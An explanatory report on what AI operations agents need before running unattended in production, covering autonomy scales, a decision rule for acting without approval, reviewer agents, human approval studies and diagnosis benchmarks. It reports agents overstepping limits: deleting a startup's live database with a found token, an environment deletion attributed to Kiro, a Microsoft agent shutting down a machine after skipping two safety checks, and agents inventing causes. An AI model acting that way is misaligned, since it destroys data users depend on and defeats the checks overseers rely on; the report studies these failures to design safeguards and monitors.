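# Requirements for moving an AI operations agent from prototype to unattended production use

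## What an operations agent does and what a prototype leaves to people

An operations agent is a language model with tools that investigates alerts from running software and may act on them. Companies that run online services have long kept engineers on call to find out what is wrong when something breaks and to stop the harm to users. An operations agent takes over part of that job. In a prototype, an engineer watches the agent, checks its conclusions and stops it when it makes a mistake. In unattended operation, nobody watches the agent or approves its actions as it takes them.

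Few agents work that way yet. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents across many industries. They found that 68% of the agents ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and that 74% of the systems depended mainly on people to judge the results. Operations agents are similarly limited. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 systems built on language models and found that fourteen gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, and only two could make changes.

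### On-call work, from alert to review

A running service produces telemetry: metrics (numbers measured over time, such as requests per second), logs (records of single events) and traces (the path of one request through the programs that handle it). Engineers usually judge this telemetry against the standard defined in Google's *Service Level Objectives*. A service-level indicator is a measure of the service, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service-level objective, or SLO, is the target for that measure. The error budget is the shortfall from 100% that the SLO allows. One Google team, described in Google's *On-Call*, aimed for 99.98% availability, which left an error budget of 0.02%, or about 26 minutes in a 90-day quarter. Teams look at how much budget remains when they decide whether to risk another release.

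An alert fires when telemetry crosses a threshold, ideally one tied to the SLO. How fast someone must respond depends on the damage. Google allows five minutes for a network outage that costs revenue and thirty minutes for a stuck batch of customer orders, while failed backups of a service that has not launched can be handled during working hours.

An engineer first triages an alert, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is, and who is responsible for it. One fault can set off alerts in a dozen dependent programs, so triage includes recognizing when several alerts belong to one incident. The engineer then diagnoses the fault by narrowing down where it lies and explaining how it produces the symptoms. This often starts from a runbook, the written instructions for handling a known kind of incident. Much of this work is tedious. In an account published in April 2026 by CNCF, a foundation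 for open-source cloud software, a two-person team at the company STCLab reported spending fifteen to twenty minutes per alert checking the program, querying metrics, searching logs, pulling traces, and trying to connect them.

Mitigation means stopping the harm to users, whether or not that removes the underlying cause. Google's *Incident Response* puts mitigation ahead of finding the root cause and recommends keeping some generic mitigations ready, such as rollback (returning a system to its earlier state) or steering traffic away from a failing region. These mitigations are imprecise, and they can cause disruptions of their own or mislead responders. In 2017, a faulty software release made Google Home speakers fetch voice-recognition files fifty times as often as expected, which exhausted a server quota. The team stopped the harm three times before it understood the fault. Between these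 mitigations, the release kept spreading, and over one weekend in June, half of users' requests failed.

An engineer has to check for recovery as well as relief. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment release that keeps data in memory without limit. Payment calls slow down, the checkout program retries them, and the added traffic slows everything further. Restarting the payment program clears the memory and the graphs improve, but the fault is still there. A rollback removes the fault, but recovery is complete only when the service meets its SLO again and the queues behind it are back to an acceptable state.

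If the on-call engineer cannot solve the problem, they escalate the incident to someone else and pass on the evidence gathered so far. After the incident, the team writes a review, usually called a postmortem, that lists things to change. One outage at Google's container service lasted nearly seven hours, involved on-call engineers from six teams, and led to 28 such items.

### How an agent works through an alert

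In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, Yildiz, whose company iLert sells an operations agent, distinguishes agents from ordinary automation. (SRE stands for "site reliability engineering", Google's name for this kind of operations work.) A workflow follows steps someone fixed in advance, while an agent is a model that runs in a loop and chooses its own next step.

Ordinary software called the harness runs that loop. It passes the alert to the model along with a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request such as "fetch the checkout logs from 02:30 to 02:40". The harness checks the request against its rules, executes it and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next call. The loop continues until the model writes a conclusion or the harness reaches a limit on steps or time. The model can reach the production system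 only through the harness, so much of an agent's safety depends on this conventional software.

When a program restarts unexpectedly at STCLab, the agent may check the exit code, then the logs, then the processor load, and nobody scripts that order. An agent that chooses its own steps wastes effort if it lacks local knowledge. STCLab's agent searched log stores for programs that sent no logs there, until the team wrote runbooks listing which sources to skip. CNCF reports that wasted tool calls fell from 16 to 2 per investigation. The team also ran one alert through the same model twice, and the investigation scored 3.6 out of 5 without runbooks and 4.6 with them. A single alert is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the reason for it is clear enough. The runbooks gave the model information it lacked and the engineers already had about which logs existed.

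### One investigation: the Kiro team's alarm

The team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product, runs the service that carries users' requests to a range of language models. The team uses an agent built on Kiro to triage alarms from that service. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* follows one of these alarms.

At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an availability alarm fired because one model's responses were stalling halfway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher, a program that watches the ticket queue, started an agent session for it. Each session begins with an index of 107 playbooks and loads the full text of one only when it matches the ticket. Loading them all would fill the agent's working context with instructions for alarms that had not fired.

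The investigation then went through five stages, which the team labels Orient, Measure, Classify, Rule out and Publish. By 2:46, 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, the agent had posted a diagnosis on the ticket. The diagnosis was that streams were stalling silently, customers were affected, and the cause was either a production bug or capacity scaling. The agent had also ruled out the competing explanations, linked each claim to the query behind it and recommended a next action. The on-call engineer read this and typed one sentence, choosing between filing an escalation and addressing the bug.

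The agent had narrowed many possible causes to two, and the response depended on which one the engineer believed. The 13 minutes 35 seconds include only the time to diagnosis, not the repair.

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads, which change nothing. Unattended sessions get read-only credentials by default, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. Only people may close a ticket or change its severity. In a typical month the agent completes about 250 unattended investigations, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. Somarouthu, who is writing for the product's maker, gives figures for speed and cost but not for how often the diagnosis was right.

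Anthropic divides the work similarly. Its *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's software build and test systems fail, and that posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One evening a colleague reported that about 44 tests had stopped running. The agent traced this to a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of software on or off, which someone had turned on that morning. The on-call engineer asked the colleague to turn it off again. A person made that change, and three minutes after the request the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

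The 96.9% is a share of calls, not a measure of safety. A mistaken read mostly wastes time, but one mistaken write action (any action that changes the production system) can take down the service.

### The checkout example

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service at 02:30. Within minutes, payments slow down, the service starts missing its SLO, and an alert triggers the operations agent. The agent has four write actions available.

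The agent can roll back the release. This removes the cause if the release is at fault, but it also removes everything else in the release, perhaps including a security fix. The agent can restart the running copies of the service, which clears their memory but may stop the fault for only an hour. It can start more copies to add capacity. This helps if there are unusually many customers, but if the bottleneck is the database behind the service, extra copies only add to its load. Or it can delete the environment (the servers, their settings and perhaps the stored orders) and rebuild it from scratch. This would clear a corrupted configuration, but it would also stop all sales during the rebuild and might destroy orders that the shop cannot restore.

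The last option has a disputed precedent. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that a customer-facing Amazon system was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let the Kiro tool make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon rejects this account, describing the event as a brief interruption to one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, which it says could have caused the same trouble with any tool. The two accounts differ on blame but are reasonably compatible for a designer's purposes, since a model may select a destructive action and access controls determine whether it goes through.

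The right choice among the four actions depends on the cause, and agents can get causes wrong in a consistent way. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gave an example in a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?* Anthropic's servers save intermediate results in a cache to avoid recomputing them. When the cache fails, the servers redo the work, and requests and errors rise together on the graph. Palcuie recalled that every time Claude looked at this graph, it diagnosed a shortage of capacity and recommended adding servers. Palcuie had corrected it "six, seven times". In the shop, the same mistake would lead the agent to add copies of a broken release.

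### What the engineer supplies

That misdiagnosis does no harm in a prototype, because the engineer working alongside it has seen this outage before, reads "capacity problem" and rejects the diagnosis. Nobody designed this check. It depends on the engineer being there, as do other things that a successful demonstration can make easy to overlook.

| What the engineer supplies | In the checkout example | What must replace it |
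|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Allows a rollback, refuses a deletion, doubts a weak diagnosis | Rules for which actions may go ahead without approval; tests of how often the agent is right |
| Permissions | Lends the agent a personal login for the evening | An identity and permissions of the agent's own |
| Presence | Interrupts the fifth restart in a row; takes over if the agent itself goes down | Limits and undo; an agent that keeps working while other systems fail |
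| A memory of what happened | Explains next morning who changed what, and why | Records that let others reconstruct the night |
| Correction | Points out the misread graph and watches for it next time | Controlled learning from corrections |
| Suspicion | Notices that a line in the logs reads like an instruction to the agent | Defences against hostile text, unsafe tools and leaked secrets |

People need a lot of training to do the work in the left-hand column. Google expects most new hires to take three to nine months to be ready for on-call work. One new team practised about two dozen subjects, including rollbacks and moving traffic away from a cluster of servers, and then shadowed experienced colleagues through their shifts. A prototype agent relies on the person working alongside it to have this training.

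A prototype that uses its developer's permissions works on the first day, so this is probably the easiest dependence on people to miss. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's rule that an agent must not run on its developers' standing credentials, because a single bad prompt could then bring down global infrastructure. Careful teams still find the arrangement convenient. The on-call agent that Anthropic describes has its own service account, but the engineer who built it also runs a separate agent that gradually rolls out new features using the engineer's own permissions.

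Suspicion is harder to hand over to an agent, because only some of it can be written as an instruction. The Kiro team requires its agent to test and rule out competing explanations before it states a conclusion, and Somarouthu says this rule helped more than any model upgrade. Other suspicions depend on history that nobody wrote down. Palcuie's example is the reason a team never tested its backup database, which an experienced colleague would know but a model reading the code would not.

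### From missing feature to safety requirement

In a prototype, the lack of an undo function is only a nuisance, since an engineer who sees metrics get worse after a restart can type the command that reverses it. This works only if the error develops slowly enough for a person to catch.

In April 2026, a coding agent working for a software startup found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting provider Railway, explains that Railway's systems honoured the request as they would any other with valid credentials. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. It required a single call with no confirmation step, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. Railway later recovered the database.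 Yildiz told SE Radio that iLert's best-prepared customers acknowledge an alert within two minutes, and allowed another two for the engineer to reach a laptop, for a total more than 26 times as long as the deletion took.

An agent can also repeat the same error many times. One out-of-date line in the Kiro team's documentation ended up in several tickets before a person noticed. The agent could only read and comment, so the damage was limited to some wrong text. With write access, it could have taken the same wrong action in every incident the line affected. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that an agent's failure can spread faster than a human operator's and have a larger blast radius, meaning that it can damage more of the system.

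Keeping an engineer in the loop for everything also slows recovery. On a service with 26 minutes of error budget a quarter, a complete outage that takes 13.6 minutes to diagnose uses more than half the budget before anyone acts. This is the practical case for unattended operation, and Google has partly accepted it. Its AI Operator, an agent that responds first to production alerts, mitigates minor incidents by itself but waits for human approval on critical operations. In the shop example, an agent allowed to act alone could roll back the release before the engineer can respond, but if its permissions also cover deleting the environment, it could do that just as quickly.

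## Autonomy: which actions may go ahead without approval

The shop has to decide in advance which of the four repairs its agent may make alone, since nobody will be there at 02:30 to approve them. It does this by giving the agent an authority level, which sets how much of the work the agent may do, from reading telemetry to acting alone. Two published scales of authority levels apply to operations agents. Both run from L0 to L4, but the same label can mean different things on each.

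### Two scales with the same labels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's autonomy scale, which is based on the jobs that people hand over to software. At L0, people investigate and repair everything themselves. At L1, the agent monitors, investigates and suggests a cause, while a person approves the repair and carries it out. At L2, the agent carries out the repair once a person approves it. At L3, it acts without approval in specific, well-defined situations. At L4, it would manage whole incidents, including kinds that no playbook covers. It would try a repair, watch the effect, and reverse it or try another until the service was stable.

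Zhao and colleagues classify a system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. An L0 system scores or ranks data that someone gives it. An L1 system explains and recommends. An L2 system chooses its own queries but only reads data. An L3 system takes a limited action after a person explicitly approves it. An L4 system acts on its own, but takes only reversible actions that people approved beforehand.

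| What the software does | Google | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or ranks data that a person supplies | No separate level | L0 |
| Explains and recommends | L1 | L1 |
| Chooses its own queries, without changing anything | L1 | L2 |
| Carries out a repair after a person approves it | L2 | L3 |
| Carries out limited repairs alone | L3 | L4 |
| Handles unfamiliar incidents alone, over many steps | L4 | No level |

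An L3 agent therefore acts without approval on Google's scale but waits for approval on the other. A team buying an "L3" agent should ask which scale the seller is using.

The scales also differ on where autonomy is heading. Zhao and colleagues have no level for an agent that improvises responses to unfamiliar incidents. They expect greater authority to come from many narrow permissions rather than from one universal operator. Google has such a level, but its requirements become much stricter well before it. Moving from L0 to L1 takes little more than useful tools that engineers adopt, while moving from L2 to L3, which removes the approval step, takes high measured precision. Google scales the rigour to the risk of an unsupervised mistake.

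*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) defines each autonomy level by three lists: the tools the agent may read with, the tools it may write with, and the checks it cannot bypass. These lists specify what the agent may do with each tool, which a level number alone does not. The paper also separates permission to draft a change from permission to apply it. Under this approach, the shop might specify that its agent may read metrics and release history, roll back the checkout service after passing certain checks, and draft a database change but not apply it.

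### Who acts alone today

Only two of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited could make changes. One of them, Nissist, carries out the troubleshooting steps that its software supports and leaves the rest to on-call engineers. It was tested in a study with 20 such engineers and five incidents. The other, STRATUS, acts alone and can undo its own changes, but its evidence comes from benchmarks. Neither has been through a controlled comparison in production. In the wider literature, only Narya has, and it predates language-model agents. Narya predicts failures and takes one of a small set of preventive actions on virtual machines, and its evaluation covers fifteen months of production use. Bilal and colleagues, who also cover computer networks, similarly found that evidence is fairly strong for reading and diagnosis but weaker for systems that come closer to making changes.

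Companies have given agents more autonomy than the researchers have, mostly on lesser incidents. Google's AI Operator, which repairs minor incidents on its own and asks for approval before critical operations, has run on thousands of incidents. After each repair, it waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. If it can't find a cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer with its findings so far. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many incidents it repaired on its own or how many of those repairs were wrong.

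Microsoft describes a simpler rule for its own product, Azure SRE Agent. The agent can read without approval, but it needs a person's approval to write unless the customer changes the setting. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, it never runs delete or remove commands and sends people to the Azure portal for those. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings for writes. In Review mode, the agent proposes a repair and an administrator approves or denies it, while in Autonomous mode, the agent acts at once and reports afterwards.

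Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, and the agent as a whole starts in that mode. But a new incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode, so its default needs checking. The approval buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure, so in either mode the agent can send an email or post to a chat channel without approval.

The reports of greatest autonomy come from customers of Devin Oncall, an operations agent that the AI company Cognition launched in October 2026. According to *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent at Reducto often repairs medium-severity problems before paging anyone, and the one at AngelList handled half of incidents from start to finish. Other customers use it only to investigate. Engineers at RV Tech, a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, review its analysis. At Modal, which runs computing infrastructure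 for AI companies, it investigates 80% of incidents before an engineer opens the thread, according to Cognition's *How Modal uses Devin to investigate 80% of its incidents*. These figures were published by Cognition, which sells the agent. The AngelList figure would be more informative with a count of how many of those incidents needed a write action and how many repairs someone later had to reverse.

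### When acting beats waiting

Whether an agent should wait for a person's approval depends on how much waiting costs and how often the agent is right. Suppose an outage costs the shop c per minute, a person takes T minutes to respond, and a wrong action adds harm H. Let p be the chance that the agent's action is right.

If the agent waits, the shop loses cT. If it acts and is right, the outage ends and the shop loses nothing more. If it acts and is wrong, the shop still has to wait for the person and suffers the added harm as well, for a total of cT + H. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p)(cT + H). Acting is cheaper than waiting when that is less than cT, which rearranges to:

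p > H / (H + cT)

Suppose the outage costs $100 a minute and an engineer needs 20 minutes, so cT is $2,000. If a mistaken rollback would add $500 of harm, the agent should roll back alone whenever its chance of being right is above 500/2,500, or 0.20. If a mistaken rebuild of the environment would destroy orders worth $500,000, the threshold rises to 500,000/502,000, or about 0.996. An agent that is right 99% of the time should therefore roll back alone but wait for the engineer before rebuilding, because rebuilding alone would cost $5,020 on average, against $2,000 for waiting.

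The rollback threshold is only 0.20 because a mistaken rollback costs little compared with twenty more minutes of failed payments. The case for autonomy is weaker when an engineer can respond faster. If someone can respond in four minutes, cT falls to $400 and the threshold rises to about 0.56.

These amounts are illustrative, and the rule rests on several assumptions that do not hold in real incidents. It assumes that the engineer finds the right repair as soon as they arrive, that a correct action by the agent ends the outage at once, and that the agent makes only one wrong action, although it may repeat its mistake in every similar incident. It treats H as a known sum, which is hardest to defend for the worst outcomes, such as the permanent loss of customers' orders. It also allows only two choices, but an agent could spend two more minutes gathering evidence or try its repair on a single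 server.

The assumption that somebody knows p probably causes the most trouble. Here p is the agent's chance of being right about this action in this incident, and an average over all incidents can be badly misleading. For example, Alex Palcuie described Claude repeatedly misreading cache failures as capacity shortages. An agent that makes this mistake could be right in 95% of incidents overall but close to 0% of those in which the cache fails.

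### Operation, target and evidence

Nobody can determine H or p from a command. Microsoft concluded that no policy can sort the difficult cases, such as restarting a program or shutting down a machine, by looking at the command alone, so it considers the operation, the target and the evidence. A restart is milder than a shutdown. The target may be a disposable test machine or something that production depends on. The evidence may show that a machine has stopped responding, or it may rest on a check that never ran.

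In the decision rule, the operation and the target largely determine H, and the evidence determines p. Timing also affects H. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that moving traffic away from a group of servers may carry little risk on a normal day but a lot during a regional peak.

Microsoft is building a guard, separate from the agent's own reasoning, that scores each proposed action on all three inputs. Low-risk actions with current evidence go ahead. Actions on critical targets, or with too little evidence, need a person's approval. Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of its design.

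In the shop, the agent might be allowed to roll back the checkout release without approval if payments slowed within minutes of the release, servers still running the old version remain healthy, and the old version is still available. But if the release also changed the format in which the shop stores orders, the old version may be unable to read the new records, and a rollback could cause the shop to lose payments that had only been slow. The agent would issue the same command in both cases, but only the first is safe without approval.

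Microsoft learned how much evidence matters from an agent assigned to deallocate virtual machines, which means shutting them down and releasing their hardware. The agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before each shutdown. On one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent recalled a similar-looking case in which deallocation had been safe, and shut the machine down. It had the authority to do so, and the command took a path that the approval policy did not intercept.

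The agent relied on its memory of an earlier case instead of making two checks on the current one. The earlier case was some evidence that deallocation is often safe, but it couldn't show whether this case was an exception, which was the purpose of the checks. The logging service's failure was also a sign that something in the system had just broken, which made past cases a less reliable guide than usual. There was probably no hurry, either. If the aim was to stop paying for an idle machine, waiting cost almost nothing, and as cT approaches zero the threshold for p approaches 1, so even a small doubt should have stopped the agent.

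A safety check needs to return pass, fail or unknown, and only a pass should let the action continue. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor on this principle for agents that handle email, documents and purchases. It classifies each proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown, and a gate blocks both violations and unknowns. With one agent, the gate cut the share of attacks that produced an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. In operations, large outages often damage telemetry, so such a rule will stop the agent most often when the engineers most want it to continue.

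An agent that stops has to leave its incident somewhere a person will find it. In *Stories from the Factory Floor*, Salem (2026) reports that when agents at the software company LaunchDarkly lack the evidence to finish safely, they move the ticket to a column named Waiting and add a comment on what a person should check. Salem had considered using the existing column for rejected tickets, but the software suppresses new alerts about faults that a person has declined to fix, so it would also have suppressed alerts about incidents that no one had examined.

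Someone also has to notice when evidence is missing. Meesala (2026), in *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents*, suggests that the agent list the evidence it lacks beside the evidence it found. Language models write just as fluently when they are wrong, so a reader can't tell from the tone how much evidence is missing.

### A second agent as reviewer

Another agent might question a diagnosis when nobody is awake to do it. At LaunchDarkly, one agent investigates an alert and writes a repair plan. A second agent rechecks the evidence against the original alert, then approves, rewrites or rejects the plan. If it approves, a third agent writes the code and asks the on-call engineer to review it, so the repair is not fully unattended. Salem reports that the second agent catches overconfident plans but doesn't say how many.

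Devin Oncall's reviewer works alongside the main agent during the investigation, checking recent reasoning and tool results for specific mistakes, such as treating a correlation as a cause or dismissing telemetry that contradicts the favoured explanation. Rachleff and colleagues give the example of a recent release, which the agent should investigate before accepting it as the explanation. Without the reviewer, an engineer would have to challenge the agent's reasoning in this way.

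How much a reviewer adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first agent. Suppose the first agent proposes a wrong repair in 10% of incidents, and the reviewer misses 10% of wrong repairs. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the first agent's mistakes, wrong repairs get through in 1% of incidents. But if both agents misread graphs in the same way, the reviewer will miss most of the wrong proposals, and the figure could be close to 10%. LaunchDarkly runs both its investigator and its reviewer on a heavier reasoning model. That makes each of them more capable, but if they use the same model, they may also make the same mistakes.

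Zhao and colleagues call this correlated agent error, and treat agreement without independent evidence as a warning sign. One system in their audit has a panel of agents vote on the cause, which reduces the problem without removing it. They recommend mixing different kinds of checks, assigning one agent to find counterevidence, and using ordinary software wherever a fixed test will do. In the shop, a short program can confirm that the old release still exists, without using a model.

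A reviewer can also go wrong by trusting the first agent's account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent that sees only the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the reviewer isn't misled by them, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile text. When Anthropic tried putting both back, the reviewer did worse. The finished version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the cases it missed, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

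This design fits a coding session better than an unattended repair. In a coding session, the reviewer can compare each action with the developer's typed request, whereas an operations agent at 02:30 has only an alert and some standing rules. The hard part is usually judging whether the evidence is real, which a reviewer can't do if it never sees tool results. Anthropic acknowledges that its reviewer can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. For operations, it probably makes more sense to hide the first agent's explanation from the reviewer but let the reviewer rerun the important queries.

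### Do people catch what they approve?

Some engineers would keep a person in charge of every production change, however good the agents become. Meesala writes that human approval "is not a temporary limitation" but part of the architecture. An agent may draft and explain a repair, but a person always decides whether to apply it. Budichenko objects in the slides for *AI Agents for Incident Response* that keeping a person in the loop doesn't work because people rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions. Yet Budichenko also advises engineers to verify high-risk actions and final decisions themselves.

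People rubber-stamp requests for at least two reasons. Automation bias leads them to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, and approval fatigue makes them less attentive after they have answered too many requests. Researchers have measured how often people approve things they shouldn't, and the rates are too high.

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that the reviewer had allowed, so combining the two would hardly have improved on the reviewer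 alone.

The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less at stake than an engineer responsible for a live service. Anthropic was also defending its decision to make the automated reviewer the default. Its usage data supports the same conclusion, though. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people seem to engage more when they can see everything the agent intends to do.

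People also miss many unsafe requests when they are fresh, so fatigue can't be the only problem. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge just twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. In some cases the agent asked to send a harmless-looking file to an approved recipient, and only the earlier steps showed that it had built the file from data the user had said to keep private. Volunteers who saw a conventional short prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 32.5% with a full log of the agent's steps, and to 24.2% with a screen that connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The sample was too small to show reliably that this screen worked better than the log.

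With better information, people took longer to decide and were slightly more cautious overall. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short prompt to 33 with the connected evidence, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. In an outage that costs $100 a minute, the extra 17 seconds would cost only about $28.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

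Asking people to write rules in advance may only postpone the decision about what an agent can do without approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Those who approved every action individually let through 40.3% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that came back to them. Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant offered to buy, so these approvals may not all have been mistakes. For an operations team, a policy in which nearly every entry is "ask" leaves the hard decisions to whoever is on call.

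The decision rule can account for weak approvers. If the approver stops a share d of wrong actions, asking for approval prevents only dH of harm, and the threshold for acting without approval becomes p > dH / (dH + cT). If an on-call engineer were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers (d = 0.136), the threshold for rebuilding the shop's environment would fall from 0.996 to about 0.971.

Even an agent that is right about rebuilds 98% of the time should not do them alone. Acting alone costs $10,040 on average. Asking the inattentive engineer costs $10,640, because the shop waits for the engineer, who usually approves the rebuild even when it is wrong. If the agent can't propose a rebuild and instead pages the engineer to find a repair, the cost is $2,000. This is a good argument for Microsoft's block on deletions. When a mistake would be very expensive, an approval button may offer little protection,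 and it can be better to remove the action from the agent's list.

Approval is still worth requiring for the actions in between if requests are rare and show the evidence for the action and its likely effect. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that requests should also show whether the action can be undone. None of these experiments tested engineers who had just been woken by a pager. They might do better than the testers because the service is their own, or worse because it is the middle of the night.

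### Promotion and demotion

Approval fatigue also undermines a common way of deciding when to trust an agent. Microsoft advises customers to watch an agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then let it act alone on the kinds of incident where they consistently approve its proposals. But people who approve 97% of requests will meet that standard for nearly every kind of incident. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

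A record of outcomes is better evidence. The shop's engineers can check, for each repair they approved, whether the service met its SLO again, whether anyone had to reverse the repair, and whether the later review confirmed the diagnosis. Google lets an agent act alone on a given type of incident only after sustained success, measured against answers that human experts have verified.

Zhao and colleagues argue that promotion should also be reversible. If the agent takes more unsupported actions, or the telemetry it depends on changes, they would return it to shadow mode, in which it works on live incidents but cannot change anything. Suppose the shop lets its agent roll back releases without approval, and six months later replaces its tracing software. The team measured p with the old traces, so the permission should lapse until the agent has been shown to perform well enough with the new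 ones.

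## Testing whether the agent is right often enough

Before the shop lets its agent roll back releases alone, it needs an estimate of p, the chance that the agent's action is right. Public benchmarks give a first estimate because they test many agents on the same failures, whose causes are known. But those failures are mostly artificial and happen in someone else's system, so the shop also has to test the agent on incidents from its own system and keep checking the agent once it acts alone.

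### Finding a cause in recorded telemetry

Many benchmarks for operations agents are collections of recorded telemetry. Researchers typically run a copy of an online service, break part of it on purpose (called injecting a fault) and save the telemetry. The agent searches the recording and names the part that failed. Early models did very poorly at this. Zhao and colleagues cite a best result of 11.34% on OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark of 335 failures with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry.

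Scores are now far higher. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 90 cases selected from eight collections, including OpenRCA and its successor. GPT-6.1 Sol, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gave a true root cause as its first answer in 87.0% of them, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 86.7%. Random guessing would succeed in about 5.5%. Only 14 of the 90 cases come from the original OpenRCA, so the 87.0% is not directly comparable with the earlier 11.34%, though most of the gain is probably real.

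The harness matters as well as the model. Bi and colleagues ran three mid-tier models in both simple harnesses and published agents. The simple harnesses, which let the model decide how to investigate, averaged 65% to 77%. The published agents, whose programs fix some of the steps in advance, averaged 16% to 53%.

An agent limited to fixed steps can misdiagnose a fault. In one case, a fault made an inventory service unreachable. The service logged no errors because it no longer received any calls, while the cart service that depended on it logged hundreds of refused connections. An agent that wrote its own queries traced those refusals to the inventory service. Another agent had to use a generic procedure that did not include reading logs, and it wrongly identified the cart service as the cause. With write access, it might have restarted the healthy cart service and left the fault in place.

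This kind of test gives the agent credit for naming the right component, but a correct answer may not be enough to decide what to do. In the shop, "the checkout service" would be correct, but the agent would still have to work out whether to roll back, restart or add copies.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

OpenRCA 2.0 also tests the agent's explanation. Each of its 500 cases includes labels for the steps by which the fault spread through the system. Zhao and colleagues report that agents named the right service in 76.0% of cases, gave a verifiable causal path in 61.5%, and found the complete set of causes in only 20.7%. If every answer with a verifiable path also named the right service, about one in five correct names came without a verifiable path.

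A repair can fail if the agent misses one of several causes. Suppose a bad release slows the shop's checkout service, and a badly chosen setting makes other programs retry every slow request many times. An agent that finds only the release will roll it back, but the retries may keep the service overloaded.

ORCA-bench contains 1,079 on-call tasks in a live system, where agents can read source code as well as telemetry. Zhao and colleagues report that agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases, though that worst figure isn't typical. Access to source code changed every measure on the benchmark, so a score from an agent that can read code is weak evidence of how an agent without that access would perform.

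Coding agents have the same problem. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which 0.5% to 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model, reached a correct patch through a chaotic or unverified process. Benchmarks give full marks to a correct answer reached by luck, but the same process may fail in the next incident.

### Repairing a live system

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests repair as well as diagnosis. It runs realistic applications on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of servers, and creates one of 90 problems. The agent can query telemetry and issue commands. It first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades with a checklist of nine yes-or-no questions. This grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. After the agent attempts a repair, ordinary software checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.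 An end-to-end success requires both a correct diagnosis and a working repair.

With models from early 2026, end-to-end success ranged from 27.4% for Kimi K2.5 in the STRATUS agent to 60.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, with GPT-5.4 in Codex at 53.3%. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, such as programs that crash and recover by themselves, diagnosis got worse for every combination of agent and model. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the failure. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

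The agents did worst on 13 problems of types missing from earlier benchmarks. In one, a disk intermittently returned read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never suggested checking the disk.

Mitigation still worked in 22% to 62% of the attempts that followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent matched a symptom to a common fix, and sometimes it detected that the failure persisted and tried something else. This may be good enough to stop the immediate harm, but without a correct diagnosis the agent can't predict whether the fault will return.

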